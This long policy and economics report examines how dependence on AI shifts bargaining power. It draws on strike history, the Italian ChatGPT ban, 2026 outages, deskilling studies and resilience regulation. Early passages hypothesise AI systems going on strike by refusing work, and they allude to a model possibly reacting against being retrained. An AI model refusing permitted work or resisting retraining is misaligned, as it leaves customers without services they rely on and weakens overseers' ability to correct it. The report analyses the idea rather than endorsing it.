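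Workers' bargaining power can fall abruptly when each of them can operate more machines. Suppose a terminal needs 100 crane drivers on a shift and has ten managers who can also drive. In a strike, the managers can keep 10% of the cranes working. If remote controls let one person run five cranes, the terminal needs only 20 drivers, and the same ten managers can keep half of the cranes working. If one person can run ten cranes, the managers can run them all, and the drivers can no longer stop the port by striking, even though each of them moves more cargo than before.

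Automation can also strengthen the bargaining power of the workers who remain. A terminal that depends on a few technicians may find it cheaper to pay them well than to risk a stoppage, if nobody else can do their job. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger at Amazon. Nantina Vgontzas argues that the company's AI-directed warehouses largely cancel workers' positional power. The review in New Politics replies that people still load lorries, pick and pack goods and fix technical faults, so they can interrupt the flow between one machine and the next. If robots took over those tasks too, workers would have few places left to interrupt it.

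Strikes have become rarer, and machines are only part of the reason. *Reconstituting strike theory for the 21st century* (Rhomberg and Lopez, 2026) describes a marked decline across the advanced capitalist world, although new kinds of strike have appeared in workplaces without unions. In the United States, strikes by 1,000 or more workers fell from 187 in 1980 to 54 in 1985. Private employers had seen Reagan replace the striking air traffic controllers, but a deep recession had also made workers afraid of losing their jobs.

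When automation takes away strikers' power, someone else may gain it. Managers who run the cranes can keep a terminal open during a strike, but they depend on the company that supplies the software. If that company can disable the software remotely, it can close the terminal without a dockers' strike.

### What does not carry over to machines

AI systems earn no wages, so they would lose no pay in a strike and would need no strike fund. The dockworkers' union would have needed about $7 million for each working day to replace half of its members' basic pay. Strikers with rent to pay may have to return to work before their employer concedes. In an AI strike, the financial deadline would fall on the operator, which would lose the customer's payments while still paying for chips and buildings. The length of the strike could therefore depend on finances that the AI systems don't control.

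Lost wages also make a human strike more convincing. When workers give up a month's pay for a raise, an employer who doubted they needed it has some reason to believe them. An AI system that loses nothing by refusing to work gives no comparable evidence. It might hold out longer, but the operator couldn't tell from the refusal alone how much the system cared about its demand.

The American government needed years to train new air traffic controllers, but an operator can start another copy of an AI model in minutes. However, copies with the same training may also refuse to work, whereas human strikebreakers are useful because they are willing to do work that the strikers refuse.

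Many of the supervisors who filled in for striking air traffic controllers in 1981 had been controllers themselves, so the government could draw many of its replacements from the same organisation. A city that automated its work long ago might have no supervisors who had ever done that work.

Governments can also punish human strikers with penalties that would have no effect on an AI system without property, a career or a family. Reagan fired the controllers, and courts fined their union and jailed some of its leaders. But human strikers have votes and neighbours, and ministers in 1974 had to consider how a large part of Northern Ireland's population would react if soldiers broke the strike. An official who ordered an operator to retrain its model would have little reason to be so cautious, unless the public had grown attached to the model or feared what it might do in response.

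The comparison works better for AI operators. The Chilean truck owners withheld their own machines, lost income while the trucks stood idle, and wanted the government to leave their property alone. But their strike required tens of thousands of owners to hold out together for almost four weeks, while a few executives at an AI company could decide to withdraw as much work.

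## What happened when AI services stopped, and whether people can take the work back

Nobody has yet withheld AI from an economy that couldn't do without it. The closest evidence comes from a four-week ban on one chatbot, an experiment with ten volunteers, and outages that mostly ended within hours. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted longer than those outages, but its users could turn to other models. These cases involved people who had recently done the work without AI, so they don't show what would happen after years without practice. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, aviation and programming.

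### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI disabled the service for users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after responding to the regulator's concerns, partly by giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data in training. The regulator had in effect used access to Italian customers as leverage to get changes from OpenAI, which left those customers without ChatGPT for four weeks.

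ChatGPT was then four months old and far weaker than the AI systems of 2026. It answered questions in a chat window, and programmers copied code from there into their own files. Unlike later agents, it could not take over a whole project.

The first estimate of the effect on programmers' output came within three weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all. They reported that the Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

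That figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day was about 2.4%, and the ban reduced it by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error includes both a fall of a tenth and a fall of nine-tenths. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose in Italy at the same time, so some programmers may have postponed a release while they looked for a way back to ChatGPT.

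The paper that replaced this one, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. The one clear loss was that Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or request) on a given day. Experienced users otherwise carried on much as before. Less experienced users' activity rose by about 10% in the first two days and by less after that, and project owners accepted more of the code they suggested.

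Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been giving these users code with errors they could not recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may simply have distracted the users.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban until four weeks after it, matching Italians with similar users in the other two countries. During the ban, the total number of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other countries. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced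 users showed no significant loss. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although that result is statistically weaker.

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. The 2024 paper mainly asked whether a user had done any productive work on a given day. A programmer who made one change instead of five still counted as active, whereas Bonabi and colleagues would have recorded four lost changes. The groups of beginners also differed. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, including people with six years on the site.

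The longer period studied by Bonabi and colleagues only partly explains why their result differs from Kreitmeir and Raschky's. Bonabi and colleagues found a loss of about 8% in the first week, which includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall change. They found no clear loss in the second and third weeks, and a loss of about 7% in the fourth. So the harm did not build up steadily during the ban or disappear once people had found workarounds.

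The two teams also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had launched in Europe, and the release dates they give support this. But their list of alternatives leaves out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and kept working in Italy. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, also stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages that Copilot supported and those it did not, which suggests few people switched to it.

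A country could bear a 6.4% loss for a month, but that figure is an average over all active programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them had relied on it, and only they lost output, their output would have fallen by about 26%.

### Four days without language models

By 2026 some people used language models for most of their working day. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to stop using them for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer, a private English teacher and a DJ. The participants wrote at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a language model, and were interviewed afterwards.

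Participants got through the four days mostly by doing less. Some sent emails in rougher English than usual, gave up on organising information, or put tasks off until the study was over. Ordinary web searches felt laborious, and several participants were surprised by how long familiar work took. They were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because it seemed an imposition, though two who did found people more useful than a model. Participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was more their own.

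All ten said that using language models had held back their skills. The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". A biology and brain engineering student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

Her remark points to a weakness in the design. People who expected to fail without AI could stay away or quit, so the study may understate how badly the most dependent would cope. On the other hand, Oh and colleagues chose participants who depended heavily on language models, and ten people can't represent a workforce. Participants also knew the tools would return after four days. Postponing work makes sense in a short stoppage with a fixed end, but it soon stops working in a dispute that might last months.

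More experienced programmers can also be reluctant to work without AI. In February 2026, METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explained why METR was having trouble repeating an earlier trial that compared programmers' speed with and without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. These people could write software before AI tools existed, so they were probably unwilling rather than unable. An employer facing a stoppage could persuade unwilling programmers by paying them more, whereas those who were unable would need time to learn.

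### What a count of outages can measure

Outages have left many more people without AI for a few hours. Ookla, the company that runs Downdetector, a website where people report that an online service is not working, counted six major disruption days in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). The total covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and if two of them failed on the same date, that counts as two days.

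Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days, and the other three services together for 12. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Claude had received almost no reports in early 2025. Part of its rise may come from having more users, because Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service got more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. If a service's median over the whole period is 30 reports, the threshold is 300. If its audience then grows until an ordinary day brings 150 reports, a day with just over twice the usual number counts as a major disruption.

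AI services can also fail when demand exceeds computing capacity, which Anthropic has blamed for some outages, according to The Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*. The article describes an outage on 24 August 2026 that lasted three hours and 24 minutes, although Anthropic identified the cause within about 20 minutes. The separate Claude service for government customers kept working throughout. Anthropic may have separated it for security and reliability, but the same arrangement would let an operator cut off some customers and spare others.

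User reports are a poor guide to how much work stopped. The August outage drew just over 1,300 reports in the United States. A shorter ChatGPT failure ten days later drew more than 35,000, according to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026), mainly because far more people use ChatGPT. Pulsetic, another tracking service, recorded a peak of 11 user reports an hour for that failure and classed it as minor in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). People who chat with a model notice at once when it stops answering, but a company's claims software that calls the same model in the background generates no user reports, even if thousands of claims are waiting.

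The reports also don't show how long a service was down. On 23 July 2026 some OpenAI users had errors for almost seven hours after an infrastructure provider's network maintenance went wrong. OpenAI (2026) wrote that service began to recover after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic caused a second round of failures. Two days later OpenAI had its fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

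### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems on the morning of 3 September. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together.

| Service | Length of disruption | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 hours 53 minutes | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 3 hours 37 minutes | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
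| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 34 minutes for the main fault; nearly 2 hours until OpenAI closed the incident | A routing error |

Accounts differ on how long OpenAI's disruption lasted. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the routing error began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and that OpenAI applied a fix at about 8:17, but that its status page later showed another period of errors. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says OpenAI resolved the incident at 9:55, which agrees with Pulsetic's archive. By the longest estimate, all three services were disrupted at the same time for about an hour and a half. The companies reported higher error rates rather than a complete stop, so many requests still got through.

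Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage but did not name them. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Neither company has confirmed a connection. If there was one, a customer who paid for Grok as a backup to Claude was relying partly on the same site for both services.

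ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect with the others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and the network company Cloudflare said its systems were working normally. ITPro also reports that some people on social media suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. OpenAI mentioned only the routing error, so this is unconfirmed, but a sudden rush of users could overload any backup without enough spare capacity.

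Cursor blamed its problems that morning on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. It had several suppliers but still had problems when two of them failed together. Duke University's IT department posted updates on Claude and OpenAI's services much as it would for a failed email system. The department confirmed at 2:33 p.m. local time that the OpenAI problem had ended, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had closed the incident (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026).

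News reports that day listed the products that had failed but not how much work people lost. The losses were probably modest for most users, who could do other work until service returned. For the same reason, an operator would gain little by threatening a three-hour stoppage. The outages are more useful as evidence about fallbacks, because they revealed links between services that customers might have thought were independent.

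### Why reliable automation weakens the fallback

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

People are badly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. Bainbridge pointed to research showing that even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practice, which automation has removed, and an operator who once ran the plant well may become clumsy after years of watching a screen. Yet operators usually have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did before.

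The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned running it by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that knowledge. She also noted that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

In the automated city, good service therefore gradually increases the provider's bargaining power. If the dispatch system failed every month, the city would keep people who could plan routes by hand. After five years without a failure, a budget officer could reasonably ask why the city still paid them.

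The operators Bainbridge described often had only minutes to react, whereas a city facing a withdrawal would have days or weeks to take back some of its work. A former lift mechanic could refresh her knowledge before most of the lifts had broken down, and people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Lost practice is more dangerous in hospitals and control rooms, where staff wouldn't have time to retrain before taking over.

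Some skills also last longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots were a little rusty at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, but had mostly kept these skills. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. If other work is similar, a mechanic may remember how to replace a cable for longer than a dispatcher remembers how to plan a day's routes for 300 vans.

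### Colonoscopy after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI itself comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that began using AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the video. After adopting the AI, the centres used it in some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

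The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about two to ten. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention and searched less carefully without it.

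Three months is a very short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and the study can't rule out other causes. Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI.

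The decline is harder to interpret because doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something else may have lowered detection in all the later examinations, such as the heavier workload or a change in the patients. Or the doctors may have become less attentive even when using AI. A trial that withdrew AI from randomly chosen doctors after different lengths of use could separate these explanations.

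If the effect is real, it is troubling because the doctors were still alternating between colonoscopies with and without AI, which gave them more practice than most workers in the automated city would get. They might recover quickly once the AI was gone for good, but the study could not test this.

### Programmers who learn with AI

The clearest experimental evidence on programmers concerns people who are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study conducted at Anthropic, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete two tasks using an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes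 sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things generally scored much better than those who had it write the code. The comparison between these smaller groups is less certain because the programmers chose how to use the assistant.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested new knowledge, so it can't show that experienced programmers forget what they already know. It is more relevant to the later generations Bainbridge described. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest Italian programmers lost the most output when ChatGPT became unavailable. If beginners produce more with AI but learn less from each task, they will still lack some skills when they become the senior staff an employer would call on in a stoppage.

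People can lose some skills without weakening the fallback. One of the Korean participants, a researcher, decided that learning to code without help was not worth her time. She may be right as long as she can get some working model. A programmer who can't work without AI can still use an open-weight model during a dispute with one company, and would be unable to work only if every usable model were gone.

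### The people who are no longer there

People who have forgotten how to do a job can relearn it, but only if their employer can still find them. Salesforce used AI agents to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. If the agents stopped and the number of requests were the same as before the cut, each remaining employee would have to handle about 80% more of them. Salesforce could call back some of the others, because it said it had moved hundreds of them to different jobs in the company.

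An employer can reverse such a cut quickly if it acts early, as an Australian case shows. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The workers' union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologised, and let the staff stay. If the bank had waited two years, many of them would have had other jobs, and those willing to return would not have known its current systems.

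Employers can also lose their future experts without dismissing anybody. If they hire fewer beginners, for whatever reason, fewer people can become experienced staff ten years later. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, with no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of the fall, particularly among programmers.

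The two kinds of loss multiply. Suppose each year 10% of the people who can do the city's work by hand leave and are not replaced, and those who remain lose 5% of their ability from lack of practice. After five years the city has 46% of its original manual capacity, and after ten years 21%. If the city's fallback of 60 a day depends entirely on these people, it falls to about 27 a day after five years. Under Nash's formula with an equal split, the provider's take then rises from 22.5 a day to almost 39, even though its systems have not improved.

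These rates are assumptions. The city could slow the decline by hiring mechanics from elsewhere or switching to another provider, but cities that automated at about the same time would be competing for the same few mechanics. The decline would also be hard to notice while the systems worked, because nobody would be testing how much the remaining staff could do.

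## Policies that would reduce or govern the dependence

A city may not discover that it has lost most of its manual skills until its systems stop. Its government can act earlier on the conditions that give somebody leverage, such as a poor fallback or the lack of any authority that could get the work restarted. Different measures protect against different parties, and most cost money even in years without a stoppage.

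| Policy | Condition it weakens | Main cost | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff, drills and stocks | Poor fallback | Pay, training time and idle goods | Operators, governments, refusing machines and accidents |
| Public or locally run open-weight models | Poor fallback | Chips, engineers and often weaker models | Operators and foreign governments |
| Several suppliers and switching rules | Slow replacement | Extra contracts, testing and integration | A single operator or model |
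| Oversight of widely used suppliers | Many customers losing service together | Tests, reports and inspections | Mainly accidents |
| Notice periods, continuity duties and emergency powers | Nobody able to override a withdrawal | Higher prices and slower shutdowns | Operators within reach of local courts |

### Keeping the fallback usable

People who can still do the work are the most general protection. They can take over no matter who has stopped the machines, but they need practice to do so. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the stars) in the late 1990s and began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation.

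The city could similarly do its automated work by hand for four days a year. Without these drills, on the earlier assumptions about departures and lost practice, its fallback falls from 60 a day to about 27 after five years. If the drills prevent the loss of ability but not the departures, the fallback is about 35 instead. When the contract is renewed, the provider gets 34.8 a day rather than 38.8, which saves the city about 1,460 a year. The drills reduce output by about 260 in the fifth year, because people working by hand produce about 35 a day instead of 100. Four days may be too few to keep every skill fresh, but the saving is large enough to cover more. Officials also learn how much of the fallback is left, provided they hold the drills on ordinary working days.

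Stocks give these people time to get organised. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. After Russia left its German gas stores nearly empty in 2021, the European Union required member states to fill theirs to 80% before the next winter and set a target of 90% for later ones. A city cannot store next month's dispatch decisions, but it can store spare parts, medicines and recent copies of its records that staff can read without the provider's software. Such copies would have helped Delta, which could not find its crews.

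A government can also keep a model of its own. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a public supercomputer. It was weaker than the leading commercial models, but a fallback for processing permits and payrolls doesn't need to match them. Providing the computing capacity to run it for a whole city is harder, since idle chips lose value quickly. A public data centre could use the chips for research in normal times and interrupt that research in an emergency.

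### How many people a hospital should keep ready

Suppose a hospital has automated its scheduling, records and pharmacy orders, and would need 200 people to do this work by hand. A day without the systems costs €2 million if nobody can step in. If a share *k* of the 200 people is available, they do the most valuable work first, and the daily loss falls to €2 million × (1 − *k*)².

European financial firms must report major technology failures, which provides a rough starting point for estimating the probability of an outage. They reported an average of 0.18 major incidents each in 2025, and about 29% of incidents came from outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. That is about 0.05 supplier failures per firm per year. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption, so a 5% yearly chance of a 20-day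 stoppage is a pessimistic assumption for accidents alone. Under that assumption, the hospital would average one outage day a year.

The reservists are employees with other jobs who practise the manual work regularly, at a cost of €5,000 each per year.

| Reservists | Yearly standby cost | Expected yearly outage loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| 50 | €250,000 | €1,125,000 | €1,375,000 |
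| 100 | €500,000 | €500,000 | €1,000,000 |
| 150 | €750,000 | €125,000 | €875,000 |
| 200 | €1,000,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |

The hospital does best with 150. In general, if *E* is the expected number of outage days a year, *L* the daily loss without a reserve and *C* the yearly cost of keeping everyone ready, the best share is

1 − *C* / (2 × *E* × *L*),

or zero if that is negative. The first reservist saves about €20,000 a year, so full-time standby staff at €50,000 each would not be worth hiring. The calculation leaves out the cost of taking reservists away from their usual jobs during an outage, which would favour a somewhat smaller reserve.

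If the yearly chance of a 20-day stoppage is only 1%, the first reservist saves about €4,000 a year, which is less than the reservist costs. Protection against accidents alone would not justify any reserve. But the supplier might threaten a 20-day stoppage and demand €5 million to call it off. Without a reserve, the hospital would lose €40 million by refusing, so it should pay. With 150 reservists, it would lose €2.5 million, which is less than the demand, so it can refuse. At the 1% risk, this reserve costs €375,000 a year more than it saves by reducing losses from accidents, so it pays for itself if it deters one such demand every 13 years.

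Hospitals left to themselves may keep too few reservists, because patients bear much of the harm. If the hospital bears only a quarter of the €2 million, the first reservist saves it at most €5,000, even at the 5% risk. It then has no financial reason to keep any, although 150 would be best overall. The gap may be wider at a port, since delays there mostly hurt shippers and factories. A government could close the gap by paying for part of the reserve or requiring a minimum.

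### Making suppliers easier to replace

A customer can switch fastest if it already uses more than one supplier. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes how the payments company Form3 runs its service on several cloud providers at once so that payments continue when one fails. This means paying for mostly duplicate connections and testing. In the city's case, a second supplier that raised the city's fallback from 60 to 80 would reduce what the first one gains by 10 a day, so the city could spend up to that much to keep the second one ready, and more if it also feared accidents.

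The European Union has tried to reduce the cost of switching cloud providers. Its Data Act has applied to cloud services since 12 September 2025, and from 12 January 2027 providers generally may not charge customers for switching or for extracting data, according to Kennedys' *From hitch to switch*. The right to switch covers most software, platforms and computing capacity sold over the internet, with exceptions for largely custom-built services and temporary trials (DLA Piper, 2025). It therefore probably covers many hosted AI services.

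Under the Act, a customer need give no more than two months' notice before the switch begins. The transition must then normally finish within 30 days. Meanwhile, the old provider must help and keep the service running, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. The customer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. The text published by DATUREX shows that the provider may withhold data about the internal workings of its service if releasing them would risk exposing trade secrets, as long as this does not impede the switch.

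Under these rules, the automated city would get back its repair histories and other records, but not the model that had learned to use them. It would still need to test the new system. After the suspension of Fable 5, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether validation procedures or industry rules required a review before they moved work to another model. The Data Act gives more help to a customer that wants to leave its supplier than to one whose supplier wants to drop it, because it gives no general right to a new contract when the old one ends.

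Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers can't create alternative suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that members of a panel of financial and technology experts reported few alternatives for AI models and computing power. The Bank also recorded their complaint in February that suppliers often changed their products at short notice. A sudden update can amount to a small withdrawal of labour if the new version can't do a task that the previous one did well.

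### Watching suppliers that everyone uses

A bank knows its own suppliers but may not know that hundreds of other banks depend on the same one. In 2024 the three most common cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that British financial firms reported, and the three most common model providers made up 44% of the model providers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

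The dependence has grown since. A survey covered in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Of the respondents, 24% claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built themselves. Most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Firms will find it hard to plan for losing a system they don't understand.

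The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical after examining firms' contracts and how easily each supplier's services could be replaced (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA*. It still had 19 names in September 2026, according to ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026), in which T-Systems promotes the inclusion of its parent company, Deutsche Telekom.

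Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle from 13 July 2026 (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

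Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the cloud companies sell access to AI models, but British oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on, which may not include those models. In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee urged the government to bring the main AI and cloud companies under the regime before 2027, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The committee welcomed the July list but said that specific AI firms might have to be designated later, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes a designation process of about six months, so a process that began in December 2026 would end in mid-2027.

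Designated companies in Britain must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. These duties should help with bad updates and overloaded data centres, but they don't oblige a supplier to keep a particular customer, let alone disobey its own government. In the EU, authorities can as a last resort tell banks to stop using a supplier that ignores recommendations. This is also a form of withdrawal, since the supplier would lose customers, but the threat is hard to make credible when the banks have no alternative supplier.

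European supervisors have so far treated advanced AI mainly as a tool for cyberattacks. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) encouraged financial firms to improve their defences and prepare for several systems failing together. The supervisors also planned to include AI risks in their 2027 examinations of designated suppliers. The statement puts no new legal duties on AI developers, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* points out, but DORA already requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to cover continuity, data return and termination. But in October 2026 Malta's regulator found that some firms had only partly included the required terms and that a few arrangements had no formal contract, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026).

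### What strike law offers

Labour law has a longer history of limiting deliberate withdrawals. The supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, accept strike bans in essential services, meaning those whose interruption would endanger people's lives, personal safety or health. These include hospitals, water, electricity and air traffic control, but generally not ports or banks. A service can also become essential if a strike lasts too long, as when uncollected rubbish becomes a health risk. Workers who lose the right to strike should get quick and impartial arbitration in return.

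By the same standard, AI systems that dispatch ambulances would be essential immediately, and those that maintain lifts might become essential after a few weeks. The ILO's condition about arbitration matters too, because if a city could force its provider to keep working at the old price for ever, the city would have the leverage and companies might avoid essential work. An arbitrator who could set a fair price would reduce that danger.

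The American Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allows the government to delay a stoppage but not to ban it permanently. If a strike or lockout would imperil national health or safety, the president can appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court for an injunction. The parties keep negotiating for 60 days while work continues. Officials then have 20 days to hold and count a workers' vote on the employer's last offer. If there is still no agreement, the injunction ends and the stoppage can resume.

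A similar delay would help the automated city. If a rival's system takes 90 days to install, the city loses 17.5 a day after an immediate cut-off, or 1,575 in total. If the provider must keep working for the first 80 days, the city loses only 175. A provider's refusal to serve resembles a lockout, but Taft-Hartley covers disputes between employers and workers, so Congress would have to pass a separate law for disputes between AI companies and their customers.

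A 2023 British law let ministers set minimum service levels during strikes in sectors such as health, transport and border security. Employers could then name the staff who had to work, and a union that did not take reasonable steps to get its named members to comply risked losing its legal protection. On the railways, the minimum was 40% of the normal timetable. When the train company LNER considered using the law in January 2024, the drivers' union announced five extra days of strikes. LNER dropped the idea and the union called off the extra days. Parliament repealed the law in December 2025.

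An AI operator could meet a minimum-service requirement more easily than a union could, because it can keep a city's ambulance dispatch running while suspending everything else. But the requirement can also make a partial withdrawal easier to sustain, since the operator faces less public anger if nobody is in immediate danger.

### Who would have to obey

An operator can promise in its contract to give notice before cutting off service, and a court can award damages if it breaks the promise. American unions must give hospitals ten days' notice of a strike, which is enough to move patients but not to install another AI system. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In the city's case, 60 days' notice would reduce the cost of a cut-off from 1,575 to 525, and 90 days' notice would remove it. Operators would still need exceptions for customers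 who don't pay or who use the service for crime, and an operator seeking bargaining power might interpret those exceptions too broadly.

In an emergency, a government may be able to order the work to continue. In April 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close Britain's last two working blast furnaces. Parliament met on a Saturday and gave ministers the power to direct the company and keep the furnaces running. This worked because the furnaces and the people who ran them were in Lincolnshire, but taxpayers then had to cover the plant's costs.

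That September, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished most of its chips, and carmakers ran short. The Dutch suspended their order in November. A government would find it even harder to control an AI service whose servers, staff and model are all abroad, because it would have nothing in its own country to seize.

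A duty to keep serving also conflicts with an order from the operator's own government to stop. The operator will usually obey the government that can jail its executives. That government answers mainly to its own courts and legislature, and in the United States the export control statute exempts decisions made under it from much of the usual judicial review. A foreign government could complain to the World Trade Organization, but trade agreements have exceptions for national security, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

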